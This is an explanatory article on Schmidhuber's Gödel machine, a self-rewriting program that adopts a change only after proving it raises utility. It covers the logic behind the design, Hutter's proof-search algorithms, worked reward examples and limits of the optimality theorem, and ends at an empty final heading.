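# Gödel machines: self-modification by formal proof, and why it does not reach concepts that have not been formalised

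## Formal proof, incompleteness and self-reference before 2003

A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a computer program that improves itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003), a technical report from the Swiss research institute IDSIA. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides which rewrites to make, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will serve its goal better than leaving the code alone. The proof starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and goal. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself.

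Requiring a proof before self-modification is attractive because, once someone has fixed the axioms, checking a proof takes no judgement. This formality also creates the rule's main limit, since a proof can only concern what its language can express. It cannot justify an improvement whose merit rests on an idea nobody has yet put into that language. Understanding how far the rule goes requires some logic from 1931 to 1955 and the two search methods Schmidhuber started from.

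### What a proof is

A formal theory consists of a vocabulary (symbols and rules for combining them into sentences), a set of axioms, and inference rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has the symbols 0, S (for "the next number after"), + and ×, and logical signs such as those for "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "if and only if" (↔) and "for all" (∀). Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). A typical inference rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by an inference rule, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. Logicians write T ⊢ φ when the sentence φ has a proof in the theory T, and T ⊬ φ when it has none.

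In this vocabulary, 1 + 1 = 2 is written S0 + S0 = SS0. The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), the first gives S0 + 0 = S0, and substituting the second equation into the first completes the proof. Checking the proof requires only comparing strings of symbols, not knowing what a number is, so a program can do it quickly. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, estimates that checking a proof l bits long takes on the order of l² steps, because for each line the checker searches the earlier lines for those it follows from.

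Finding the proof is much harder than checking it. There are almost 2^(l+1) strings of up to l bits, and a blind search may have to go through most of them. Checking a 1,000-bit proof takes about a million steps, up to a constant factor, while a blind search for it may face roughly 10^301 candidates. Cleverer search helps in particular cases, but no general method can determine in advance how long the shortest proof is, or whether one exists. If no proof exists, the search may run for ever.

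### Sentences about proofs and programs

Gödel assigned a code number to every symbol and, from those, to every string of symbols, much as a computer stores text as binary digits that can also be read as a number. Checking a proof becomes a calculation on numbers, and arithmetic can express any such calculation. So there is a formula Proof(p, n), built from ordinary arithmetical symbols, that holds exactly when p is the code of a proof of the sentence with code n. The formula Prov(n), "there is a p such that Proof(p, n)", expresses that this sentence is provable. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the code number of φ and shorten Prov(⌜φ⌝) to □φ.

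The same coding works for programs, because a program is a string and so is each state of the computer running it. Hutter relies on two formulas about programs. One holds when two programs compute the same function, and the other holds when a program takes exactly n steps on a given input. A theory can also describe the program that searches for proofs in that same theory.

Self-reference also requires the diagonal lemma, which states that for any formula F(x) there is a sentence G such that T ⊢ G ↔ F(⌜G⌝). In words, G is true exactly when its own code number has the property F. To build G, let d(n) be the code number of the formula produced by replacing the variable in the formula with code n by the numeral n. Let a be the code of the formula F(d(x)). Substituting a for x gives F(d(a)). By the definition of d, the number d(a) is the code of F(d(a)) itself, so F(d(a)) is the required G. Programmers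 use the same trick to write a program that prints its own source code.

### The incompleteness theorems

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it, any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic in it leaves some sentences of its own language neither proved nor disproved. In symbols, for such a theory T there is a sentence G with

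T ⊬ G and T ⊬ ¬G.

The idea is to apply the diagonal lemma to unprovability, which yields a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T proved G. The proof would be a finite object that T could check, so T would also prove □G, and from that ¬G, which makes T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof of G. Since G is true exactly when it has no proof, G is true. (Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that ¬G has no proof either; J. Barkley Rosser removed it in 1936 with a modified sentence.)

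The second theorem concerns one particular unprovable sentence. Let Con(T) be the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which is true exactly when T is consistent. If T is consistent, then

T ⊬ Con(T).

The argument of the previous paragraph is itself elementary mathematics about finite strings. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen, 1998) describes the proof of the second theorem as essentially carrying out that argument inside T, which gives T ⊢ Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out. Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory, but that theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency either.

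Consistency is a weaker guarantee than soundness. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, but a consistent theory can have false theorems. An example is arithmetic plus the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". Assuming that arithmetic is in fact consistent, the added axiom is false. It could produce a contradiction only if arithmetic proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The resulting theory also has false theorems about programs. For example, it proves that a program that goes through the proofs of arithmetic one by one and halts when it finds a contradiction will eventually halt, when in fact the program runs forever. Anyone who acted on that theorem would be acting on a falsehood, and the theory would never produce a contradiction that revealed the error.

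### Truth, and trust in one's own proofs

It would be convenient if a theory could at least state that it is sound, in a sentence like "everything provable is true". Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that it cannot, because arithmetic has no formula for truth. In symbols, no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic satisfies

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ of that language. The reason is the old paradox of the liar. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), while the requirement on True gives True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, and the two contradict each other. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but that language then lacks a truth predicate of its own. Provability, by contrast, arithmetic can define perfectly well, as Prov shows. For a machine that changes itself on the strength of theorems this matters a good deal, since what its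 designers want is that the rewrite really is better, and what the machine can test is that a proof exists.

What remains is to vouch for soundness one sentence at a time. For a given φ, can T prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ"? One would expect so, since this looks like the least that anyone who uses T believes about it. Martin Löb settled the matter in 1955:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only if it proves φ. Let φ be the sentence that a particular program halts. Unless T proves that the program halts, it cannot prove even that the program halts if T proves it does.

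The argument uses a self-referential sentence similar to the liar. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and reason inside T. If L is provable, then so is the equivalent sentence □L → φ. □L is also provable, because the provability of L is itself provable. Hence φ is provable, and by the supposition φ holds. This establishes □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L, hence □L, and hence φ.

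Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1, because □φ → φ is then equivalent to Con(T). Löb's theorem is used again later to discuss whether a machine can justify a successor that relies on the same theory.

### Levin's universal search

Schmidhuber's other starting point was work on searching for programs. Leonid Levin described the older method, Levin search, in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where multiplying the factors verifies the answer. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side, giving each program p a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time, where l(p) is its length in bits. It stops when a program's output passes the check. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the search as a loop that sets a total time limit, tests every program for no longer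 than its share of that limit, and, if none succeeds, doubles the limit and starts again.

If a program p, of length l(p) bits, solves a problem in a given time, including the time to check the answer, Levin search solves it within 2^(l(p)) times as long. This factor depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. In O() notation, which drops constant factors, Levin search is therefore as fast as the best program for the task, known or unknown. The constant matters in practice because it is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit one. Hutter points out that researchers had nevertheless applied Levin search successfully to some rather difficult machine-learning problems.

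The need for a quick check is the more basic restriction. An agent that tries to collect reward over its lifetime cannot compare candidate behaviours by running each one to the end, because, as Schmidhuber observes, the first such test would use up its whole life. The agent needs a substitute for the test, and one possibility is a proof about how the behaviour would turn out.

### Hutter's searches through proofs

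Marcus Hutter, also at IDSIA, used proofs in that role. His 2002 algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, takes an input x and a formal specification of a function f, which can be a slow program for f. It then runs three processes at once.

- One, with 10 per cent of the computing time, goes through all proofs of a formal theory in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program computes f within some time bound, for every input, that program goes on a list with its bound.
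- Another 10 per cent goes into working out what the listed bounds come to for the input x, so as to keep track of the program with the lowest one.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes into running the current favourite for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, changing to a better program between rounds if one has turned up.

Restarting with doubled budgets wastes at most a factor of four, and because this process has only 80 per cent of the time, four becomes five. For any program p that provably computes f within the time bound t(x), Hutter's theorem reads

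time of HSEARCH on x ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p and not on x. Hutter could bring the 5 down to just above 4 and no further. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) also gives the factor as 5, whereas Schmidhuber credits HSEARCH with a factor of 1 + ε, for ε as small as one likes.

Matrix multiplication illustrates the theorem. The school method for two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and a known algorithm takes on the order of n^2.81. If a method of order n² log n exists, along with a proof that it works and keeps to that bound, HSEARCH will come within a factor of five of it on large enough matrices, even if no one has discovered the method. The drawback is the constant c, which covers the time needed to reach the right proof and grows as 2 to the power of that proof's length. Hutter concedes that it "somewhat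 spoils the practical applicability" of the algorithm, which understates the problem.

Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the second incompleteness theorem also applies to HSEARCH. The argument that HSEARCH always gives the right answer is sound, but it cannot be formalised in the theory whose proofs HSEARCH searches. HSEARCH relies on whatever that theory proves about programs, so proving HSEARCH correct within the theory would amount to proving there that the theory is consistent.

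Hutter had a parallel construction for an agent that acts in a world and receives rewards. His AIXI is an idealised agent that chooses actions by their expected future reward, averaged over all computable environments with more weight on the simpler ones. Because no computer can run AIXI, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) added a limited version, AIXI(t,l), which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle of action and perception. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect, and AIXI(t,l) chooses the program with the highest estimate. To prevent programs from being chosen for inflated estimates, it admits only those with a proof, at most L bits long, that they never overestimate.

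All the proving happens in a setup phase before the agent acts. Schmidhuber gives the setup time as of order L · 2^L. Hutter gives it as L² · 2^L, both in the 2000 paper and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), since there are 2^L candidate strings and each takes about L² steps to check. The difference is negligible next to the exponential factor. After setup, each cycle takes time of order t · 2^l, because the agent runs every admitted program and follows the one with the highest estimate. A program that acts well is still excluded if its estimates have no short enough proof, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists this among the construction's limitations.

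HSEARCH switches to faster programs as it finds proofs about them, and AIXI(t,l) chooses in each cycle among the programs that its setup phase admitted. In both systems, the proof searcher itself stays as Hutter wrote it. It tries candidate proofs by brute force, and neither system could switch to a far better search order even if it had proved that the order was better. Schmidhuber estimates that the resulting constant slowdowns are typically far greater than 10^1000, and objects that O() notation hides them even though they still affect an agent with a finite life. Gödel's coding shows that a theory can describe the program that searches it for proofs, which raises the question of whether the same kind of proof could be used to improve the proof searcher itself.

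## The 2003 design and how it accepts a rewrite

Schmidhuber made the proof searcher an ordinary part of the program, stored in the same memory as the rest and open to the same rewriting. He released the first version of the design in September 2003 and was still revising it in December 2006. The design had to let the program reason about itself even though it keeps changing as it runs, and it had to let a line of symbols in a proof trigger an action in the computer.

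### The machine's memory and software

The machine runs in cycles numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a lifetime T that its designers may or may not know. The whole content of its memory at cycle t, including programs, data and processor registers, is one string of bits, the state s(t). Everything outside the machine is the environment, Env(t). In each cycle the hardware performs one elementary operation, and a fixed function F gives the result:

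s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

For a modern processor, F sums up what each machine instruction does to memory and registers. The notation s[m:n](t) picks out bits m to n of the state at cycle t. Some stretches of the state have names, and Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, includes a diagram of the memory as it stands before the first rewrite. In outline:

| Part of the state | Contents | What can change it at first |
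|---|---|---|
| time | the number of the current cycle | the hardware |
| x | the latest input, which may include a reward | the environment, when a program requests input |
| y | the output, such as commands to a robot's motors | the problem solver |
| p | the software, which starts out as p(1) | only a switchprog |
| proof | the proof under construction | the proof instructions described below |
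| switchprog | the candidate program for rewriting the machine | the instruction set-switchprog |
| switchbit | 0, or 1 once a rewrite is under way | the instruction check() |
| scratch storage | temporary results | programs that build proofs |

Once a switchprog runs, it may overwrite all of this except the parts reserved for the hardware and the environment, such as time and x.

The initial software p(1) contains the axiom system A and two programs that take turns on the processor. One is a problem solver, e(1), which turns inputs into outputs and can be any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other is the proof searcher. Each gets a fixed share of the cycles, so until the first rewrite the machine behaves like e(1) on a slower computer.

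The goal is to maximise a utility function u, usually the expected sum of the rewards still to come:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(t) is the reward in cycle t, and E[ … | s, Env ] is the expected value given the present state and environment. Because the sum runs over the remaining cycles of a single life, the machine gives up reward whenever it searches for proofs in cycles that the solver could have used to earn it.

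### Proof techniques and the six instructions

The Gödel machine's searcher goes through *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, whereas Hutter's algorithms try proofs in order of length. A short program with a loop can write a very long proof, so the searcher reaches long but repetitive proofs early. It divides its time among techniques much as Levin search does among programs. After each run, it undoes whatever the technique wrote and starts the next technique with an empty proof.

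A technique can read any part of the state, including the code of the searcher that is running it. It can do arithmetic and write on its scratch storage as it likes. Only six instructions, however, can alter a proof, put forward a candidate rewrite or start one:

- **get-axiom(n)** appends the nth axiom of A to the proof. Besides describing the machine, its environment and its goal, A includes the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.
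- **apply-rule(k, m, n)** applies the kth inference rule, such as modus ponens, to theorems m and n of the current proof and appends the result. If the rule does not fit the two theorems, the searcher breaks off the technique.
- **delete-theorem(m)** removes theorem m to free memory, after which apply-rule can no longer use it.
- **set-switchprog(m, n)** copies bits m to n of the scratch storage into switchprog.
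- **state2theorem(m, n)** reads bits m to n of the state and appends a theorem recording what they were at a particular cycle.
- **check()** tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem and, if so, starts the rewrite.

The Gödel machine does not need to search a finished proof for mistakes, as an ordinary proof checker does, because none of its instructions can write a mistaken line. The proof starts empty, so it contains no errors. From there, get-axiom adds only axioms, apply-rule adds only what follows from lines already present, and state2theorem adds only observations that have passed a safety test. Deleting a line, which only saves space, cannot make the remaining lines false, but it may remove premises that an outsider would need to check the proof. The guarantee then rests on how the machine produced the lines. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*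 (2005), an earlier and shorter account by Schmidhuber, omits deletion and has five instructions.

All of this guarantees validity only relative to the axioms A. If the designers include a false statement about the environment among them, get-axiom appends it just as it would a true one. The guarantee also assumes that the hardware behaves as the hardware axioms describe. Real hardware makes errors, and Schmidhuber suggests a realistic machine might have to work with statements that hold only with a certain probability.

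### The target theorem

A proof leads to action only if it ends in a line of one particular form. In the notation of the 2005 account, the target theorem is

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ].

The sign ⊕ means "with this bit replaced". The left side is the utility of the machine's state at cycle t₁ with switchbit set to 1, which passes control to the current switchprog. The right side is the utility of the same state with switchbit set to 0, which lets p continue. The theorem means that running switchprog at cycle t₁ has higher utility than letting p continue. The design's optimality theorem depends on the fact that continuing includes searching for other rewrites and perhaps making one of them.

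The December 2003 text words the comparison differently. It reads, roughly: if switchbit is 1 at t₁ then u is Q₁, and if switchbit is 0 then u is Q₂, so Q₁ > Q₂. This fails as ordinary logic because the bit has only one value at t₁. The conditional for the other value is therefore true whatever number one chooses, and nothing follows about which number is larger. The ⊕ form avoids this problem because u is a function of states and can be evaluated for a state that never occurs, just as one can assess a chess position that no game has reached.

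A proof only has to show which utility is larger, without working out either one exactly. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse.

Target theorems differ only in the number t₁, so check() recognises one by comparing the last line of the proof with a template that has a gap for that number. It does not examine the switchprog, estimate its quality or run it on test cases. The designers made the judgement about what counts as better earlier, when they wrote u and the other axioms.

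### Why the theorem carries a time

Building a proof takes many cycles, and the value of a rewrite changes as the machine's life runs out. A theorem about the present moment would be out of date before check() could act on it. The proof technique therefore picks a cycle t₁ a little way ahead and proves the theorem about that cycle. When the technique calls check(), the following happens:

1. check() compares the last theorem with the template. If they do not match, nothing further happens.
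2. A short built-in routine works out whether there is enough time to set switchbit before the clock reaches t₁. If there is not, check() stops there.
3. Otherwise check() sets switchbit to 1, which no other instruction can do.
4. It then reads the clock repeatedly until time is greater than t₁, and passes control to switchprog.

The machine waits in the last step because the theorem is about a state where switchbit is 1 at exactly cycle t₁. If the proof comes too late, its last line may still be true, but the machine can no longer act on it. The technique must then derive a new theorem with a later t₁.

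The time switchprog takes to run counts against it because those cycles come after t₁ and are included in the sum in u. The wait before t₁ is excluded because both sides of the inequality start at t₁. A technique that set a distant t₁ could therefore delay the proof search for a long time without making the theorem harder to prove. Schmidhuber intends t₁ to be "in the near future", but the form of the theorem does not require this.

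### How the code can describe itself

The machine needs axioms about its own initial software, p(1), to reason about the effect of a rewrite, and p(1) contains those axioms. This looks circular, since a string of bits cannot contain a complete copy of itself and anything else when the copy would fill the whole string.

Schmidhuber deals with this in a sentence, by noting that software may include a program that can print the software. The method is the one behind Gödel's diagonal lemma, and an instruction in English shows how it works:

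*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who carries out this instruction writes down the whole instruction, including the quoted part. The instruction contains only one quotation and avoids an endless series of nested copies by using the quoted words twice, once as text to print plainly and once as text to print in quotation marks. A program can do the same with a stored string, and it can contain any amount of other code, provided the string describes that code too.

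John von Neumann met the same problem in the late 1940s when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his conclusion that such a machine needs two parts, a working mechanism and a tape that describes it. The mechanism follows the tape to build the new machine and copies the tape for it. The general result for programs is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which lets a programmer write any program as if it had its own source code available as data. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine, and they show that a self-improving program built this way is equivalent, under their definition, to a Gödel machine.

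In the Gödel machine, the self-description takes the form of axioms about the initial state, such as

s[7:9](1) = 010,

which states that bits 7 to 9 were 010 at the first cycle. Writing out such an axiom for every stretch of memory would take more room than the memory has. The machine stores a method for reconstructing the initial state instead, and get-axiom can use it to produce the axiom that a proof needs. Together with the hardware axioms, which give the effect of each operation, these axioms allow proofs about what any part of p(1) will do, including the proof searcher. They do not make such proofs short. The description need not be complete either, since many theorems about the machine's behaviour do not depend on every bit of its initial state.

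### Turning memory into theorems

In principle, a proof could establish the present content of a memory cell by starting from the initial state and following every operation since. That would usually take far too long, and it would be impossible where inputs from an unpredictable environment had affected the cell. The machine can simply look instead, and state2theorem turns what it finds into a line of the proof. For example, a technique that calls state2theorem(6, 9) at cycle 7,770,000 might obtain

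s[6:9](7775555) = 1001.

The gap of 5,555 cycles is the time the instruction needs for its preliminary test and for reading the clock, which keeps advancing. The theorem states only that the bits were 1001 at that cycle, so it stays true when the bits change. Such theorems let proofs use the results of past computations and everything the environment has sent. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

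The reading routine can report a false value if the memory changes while it reads. Suppose a cell holds 01 and changes to 10 after the routine has read the first bit. The routine then reports 00, which the cell never held. A single false line like this can contradict other theorems and ruin every proof that uses it. Reading itself changes some parts of the state. The instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, moves with every step of the routine, and the routine's temporary variables change as it works. So state2theorem first runs a fixed test of whether the requested bits could change while it reads them. If they could, it adds nothing to the proof.

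The hardware can reduce the problem by periodically storing a copy of its fast-changing values, which a proof technique can then read. Sometimes a technique can also deduce a value that it cannot observe. For example, because the code is known, it may be able to prove where the instruction pointer will be at a given cycle. Other values cannot be obtained by either method, because the program shares its memory with the thing it measures. Schmidhuber compares this limit with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though the resemblance is loose.

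Observing an input shows which bits arrived, but not whether the message in them is true. The designers can, however, add an axiom that treats specially marked inputs as theorems, so that a human teacher can supply results the machine would take too long to prove. Schmidhuber notes that this could greatly speed up the search, but calls it potentially dangerous. The correctness of every later proof would depend on the teacher, since no instruction would check what the teacher sent.

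### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A machine earns a reward of 1 for each job it finishes, and the environment gives at most one reward in any 20 consecutive cycles. The solver needs 20 cycles of processor time per job, but the proof searcher uses every second cycle, so the solver finishes a job every 40 cycles. The machine's life ends with cycle 7,999,999. The candidate rewrite gives all the cycles to the solver, which doubles the solver's speed and shuts down the proof searcher. Schmidhuber lists changing this time-sharing among the simplest rewrites, and accepts that in some environments a Gödel machine would do best to delete its proof searcher.

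| Cycle | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000,000 | none | The searcher empties the proof and starts technique w. |
| 6,000,400 | set-switchprog(1, 300) | The 300-bit rewrite program that w has written goes into switchprog. |
| from 6,001,000 | get-axiom, many times | Axioms about the hardware, p(1), the rewards, the environment and u go into the proof. |
| 6,300,000 | state2theorem, twice | Two theorems record the present contents of p and switchprog. |
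| from 6,310,000 | apply-rule, many times | The proof grows to line 813. |
| 6,899,000 | apply-rule(1, 812, 813) | Modus ponens appends the target theorem with t₁ = 7,000,000. |
| 6,900,000 | check() | The last line fits the template and there is time, so switchbit becomes 1. |
| 7,000,001 | none | The clock has passed t₁ and control goes to switchprog. |

Most of the proving happens in the long series of apply-rule steps, which must establish how much reward each choice yields. At cycle 7,000,000, a million cycles remain. Suppose it can be proved from the hardware axioms that the switch takes at most 1,000 of them. In the other 999,000, the solver finishes a job every 20 cycles, so switching yields at least 49,950 rewards.

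The proof must also set an upper limit on what the machine could earn without the switch, including through any other rewrite it might find later. Suppose w ends if check() does not start the rewrite, and the proof shows that any new technique would need at least 10,000 cycles to reach a target theorem. The old solver earns 250 rewards during those cycles. After that, the best possible program could earn at most one reward every 20 cycles, or 49,500 in the remaining 990,000 cycles. Without the switch, the machine therefore earns at most 49,750 rewards, which is fewer than 49,950.

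This comparison holds only if the memory at cycle 7,000,000 has the expected contents. Line 812 states that switchprog will hold the 300-bit program at that cycle and that p will still equal p(1). Line 813 states that if line 812 is true, the target theorem holds. Applying modus ponens to the two lines gives the target theorem, which is all that check() examines.

If w had called check() at cycle 7,000,100, check() would have rejected the rewrite, although the theorem was correct. The example also shows why an old theorem cannot be used in place of a new one. With only 2,000 cycles left, switching would guarantee 50 rewards, and carrying on would also give 50. With 1,500 left, switching would guarantee 25 and carrying on would give 37, so the rewrite would reduce the total reward.

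Shutting down the proof searcher made the first estimate easy, because nothing could change the solver after the switch. Many useful rewrites would leave the searcher running. Switchprog would then set switchbit back to 0 and return control to p, and the search would continue from where it stopped. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. He suggests that its usefulness may be easy to prove, because making the change takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime. But the proof must also account for the later rewrites that the faster searcher will accept. If it argues that those rewrites will be good because the machine will have proved them good, it assumes that the theory's theorems are true, and Löb's theorem restricts when the theory can prove this about itself.

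## What the optimality theorem guarantees and what proof search costs

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is an argument that a Gödel machine does not get stuck at a local optimum, even though it adopts the first rewrite it can prove worthwhile. A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, although better solutions exist elsewhere.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers any utility function u that has a formal definition and any consistent axiom system A. If the machine proves a target theorem and therefore runs the current switchprog, then, according to Schmidhuber,

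utility of starting this switchprog > utility of waiting for the searcher to produce another one later.

The short proof compares running the current switchprog at cycle t₁ with continuing to search. The value of continuing already includes every switchprog, possibly infinitely many, that the searcher would later find and run. If these made continuing the better option, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that a consistent A could not prove it.

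Most of this argument restates the target theorem. The inequality in the Global Optimality Theorem is the one the machine has just proved, and the argument adds only that it is true. Finding the proof is the hard part. Michael Zhang, in *Godel Machines*, a commentary written as a doctoral student at Toronto, remarks that assuming a searcher able to handle this expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine would amount to general artificial intelligence, building one must be as hard as building general artificial intelligence. The proof need not compute either utility, but comparing them can require a great deal of knowledge about the searcher.

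### What the proof has to settle

For example, a machine might have a lifetime of 1,000 steps and a present policy that earns 1 per step. At step 100, the proof searcher has a candidate policy that would earn 1.5 per step. Switching to it takes 20 steps, during which the machine earns nothing, and deletes the searcher. The remaining 880 steps would then earn 880 × 1.5 = 1,320.

The value of waiting depends on what the searcher would find. Suppose it would find only one program worth adopting, which earns 2 per step and has the same 20-step changeover.

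- If it finds this program at step 300, the machine earns 200 before the changeover and 680 × 2 = 1,360 after it, or 1,560 in total. Waiting is better.
- If it finds the program only at step 600, the machine earns 500 before the changeover and 380 × 2 = 760 after it, or 1,260 in total. Switching is better.

If the searcher finds the 2-per-step program at step k, waiting is worth 1,860 − k, which equals the value of switching now when k = 540. A proof of the target theorem must therefore rule out that the searcher finds such a program by step 540. For a program earning 3 per step, the proof must rule this out up to step 760. This is harder than proving that the candidate earns 1.5 per step against the current program's 1.

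One way to prove such a thing is to work out what the searcher will do. Simulating the search step by step takes at least as long as the search itself, so the answer arrives too late. The proof needs a shortcut, such as showing that no proof technique short enough to be run before step 540 can produce a relevant theorem.

The other way is to show that nothing the searcher could find would be good enough. Schmidhuber's example is an environment in which pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. The initial solver is Hutter's AIXI(t,l), which has a huge setup phase. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the setup and press the lever. No later discovery can beat the maximum, so the proof need not predict what the searcher would do. In the 1,000-step example, this shortcut would work if the axioms implied that no program can earn more than 1.5 per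 step.

A person with neither kind of proof could still weigh the odds. They would switch if they thought the chance of discovery at step 300 was below one in five and otherwise expected it at step 600, since at exactly one in five the average value of waiting is 1,320. The Gödel machine cannot do this with ordinary probability theory, so without a proof it keeps its present policy. The expectation in u covers the environment's possible behaviour, but what a deterministic searcher will find from given inputs is a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability theory does not provide odds on such facts.

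### The relaxed version

Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem replaces > with ≥, so proving it guarantees only that starting the switchprog is at least as good as waiting. If the searcher would find the 2-per-step program at exactly step 540, both options are worth 1,320, and the machine could switch under the relaxed theorem but not under the strict one.

Schmidhuber uses the relaxed version for a decision under time pressure. At eight in the evening, the machine's fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour, so there is no time to plan the best route. A limited rewrite sends the machine to the shops at once and leaves the route, and everything it will do tomorrow, to be decided later. He expects such rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones, because they leave the less urgent choices open.

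The relaxed rule prevents losses but does not guarantee any gain, because "at least as good" includes changes that achieve nothing. If the remaining rewards will arrive whatever the machine does, the rule accepts every switchprog that does not affect them, including one that deletes the proof searcher.

### One level instead of many

Self-improving systems raise an old worry about regress. One program solves problems, a second improves the solver, a third might improve the improver, and each new level needs its own justification. Schmidhuber's answer is that a proof of a target theorem justifies all the levels at once, so that all possible meta-levels "are collapsed into one". The left side of the theorem's inequality is the utility of the machine's whole remaining life after the switch, which includes the effects of every later change the new code will make to itself. A rewrite that sped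 up the solver but left behind a searcher prone to ruinous changes would therefore have low utility.

In the 1,000-step example, suppose that the candidate keeps the searcher and the changeover only interrupts the search, so that the machine finds the 2-per-step program at step 320 instead of 300. It then earns 200 × 1.5 = 300 between steps 120 and 320, loses 20 steps to the second changeover, and earns 660 × 2 = 1,320 over its remaining 660 steps. The total is 1,620, against 1,560 for waiting. The 1.5-per-step policy is therefore worth adopting at step 100 only if the searcher survives, and the target theorem accounts for this without a separate rule about protecting the searcher.

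In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture text published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber describes the current change as provably a useful basis for all the future changes it affects. This is a claim about their total effect, so it does not imply that each later change will be an improvement. A rewrite may replace the proof rule with a quick rule of thumb that sometimes goes wrong, provided the machine can prove that the time saved outweighs the expected mistakes. Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 would cover that rewrite but none of the changes later made by rule of thumb. If the new code keeps the proof rule instead, the difficulty with Löb's theorem mentioned earlier remains.

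The short proof of the theorem does not use the absence of unmodifiable software, although Schmidhuber writes that the theorem depends crucially on it. A machine with a fixed searcher could make the same comparison between switching and waiting, but over a narrower range of rewrites. Full modifiability matters because it extends that range to rewrites that speed up the searcher itself.

### What "globally optimal" leaves open

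The theorem compares a rewrite with waiting, not with every possible program. In his lecture, Schmidhuber goes further and says the proof implies that no alternative rewrite is better than the one found. The example contradicts this. If the searcher would reach the 2-per-step program only at step 600, the machine can prove that switching to the 1.5-per-step program is better than waiting, 1,320 against 1,260. But adopting the 2-per-step program at step 100 would have yielded 1,760, so a better rewrite exists that the machine has not yet found.

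The guarantee is therefore relative to the initial searcher, as Schmidhuber acknowledges in his paper. Two machines could have the same goal, axioms and starting policy but different searchers, and each might be able to prove what its own searcher will find. If the first machine's searcher would find the better program at step 300, that machine declines the candidate earning 1.5 per step and ends with 1,560. If the second machine's searcher would not find it until step 600, that machine accepts the candidate and ends with 1,320. Both rewrites are globally optimal in the theorem's sense. A worse searcher makes the condition easier to satisfy, because it makes waiting worth less. If the searcher would never find anything else, waiting is worth 900, and a candidate earning 1.03 per step satisfies the condition.

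Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found a more severe dependence on initial choices in AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI measures an environment's simplicity by the length of its program, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Some choices of machine make AIXI misbehave drastically. Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in one, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer AIXI. Schmidhuber's theorem does exclude many rewrites, because they fail the comparison, but calling a rewrite optimal still tells us little until we know what the designers chose at the start.

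The guarantee is also relative to the utility function u. Schmidhuber considers a switchprog that would install a bogus utility function promising huge rewards soon. The machine would reject it, because under the target theorem every change, including a change of goal, is judged by the present u. This also protects a badly chosen u. The optimality theorem covers only rewrites that take place, so a machine that never proves a target theorem satisfies it trivially, however poor its initial policy.

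### Is consistency enough?

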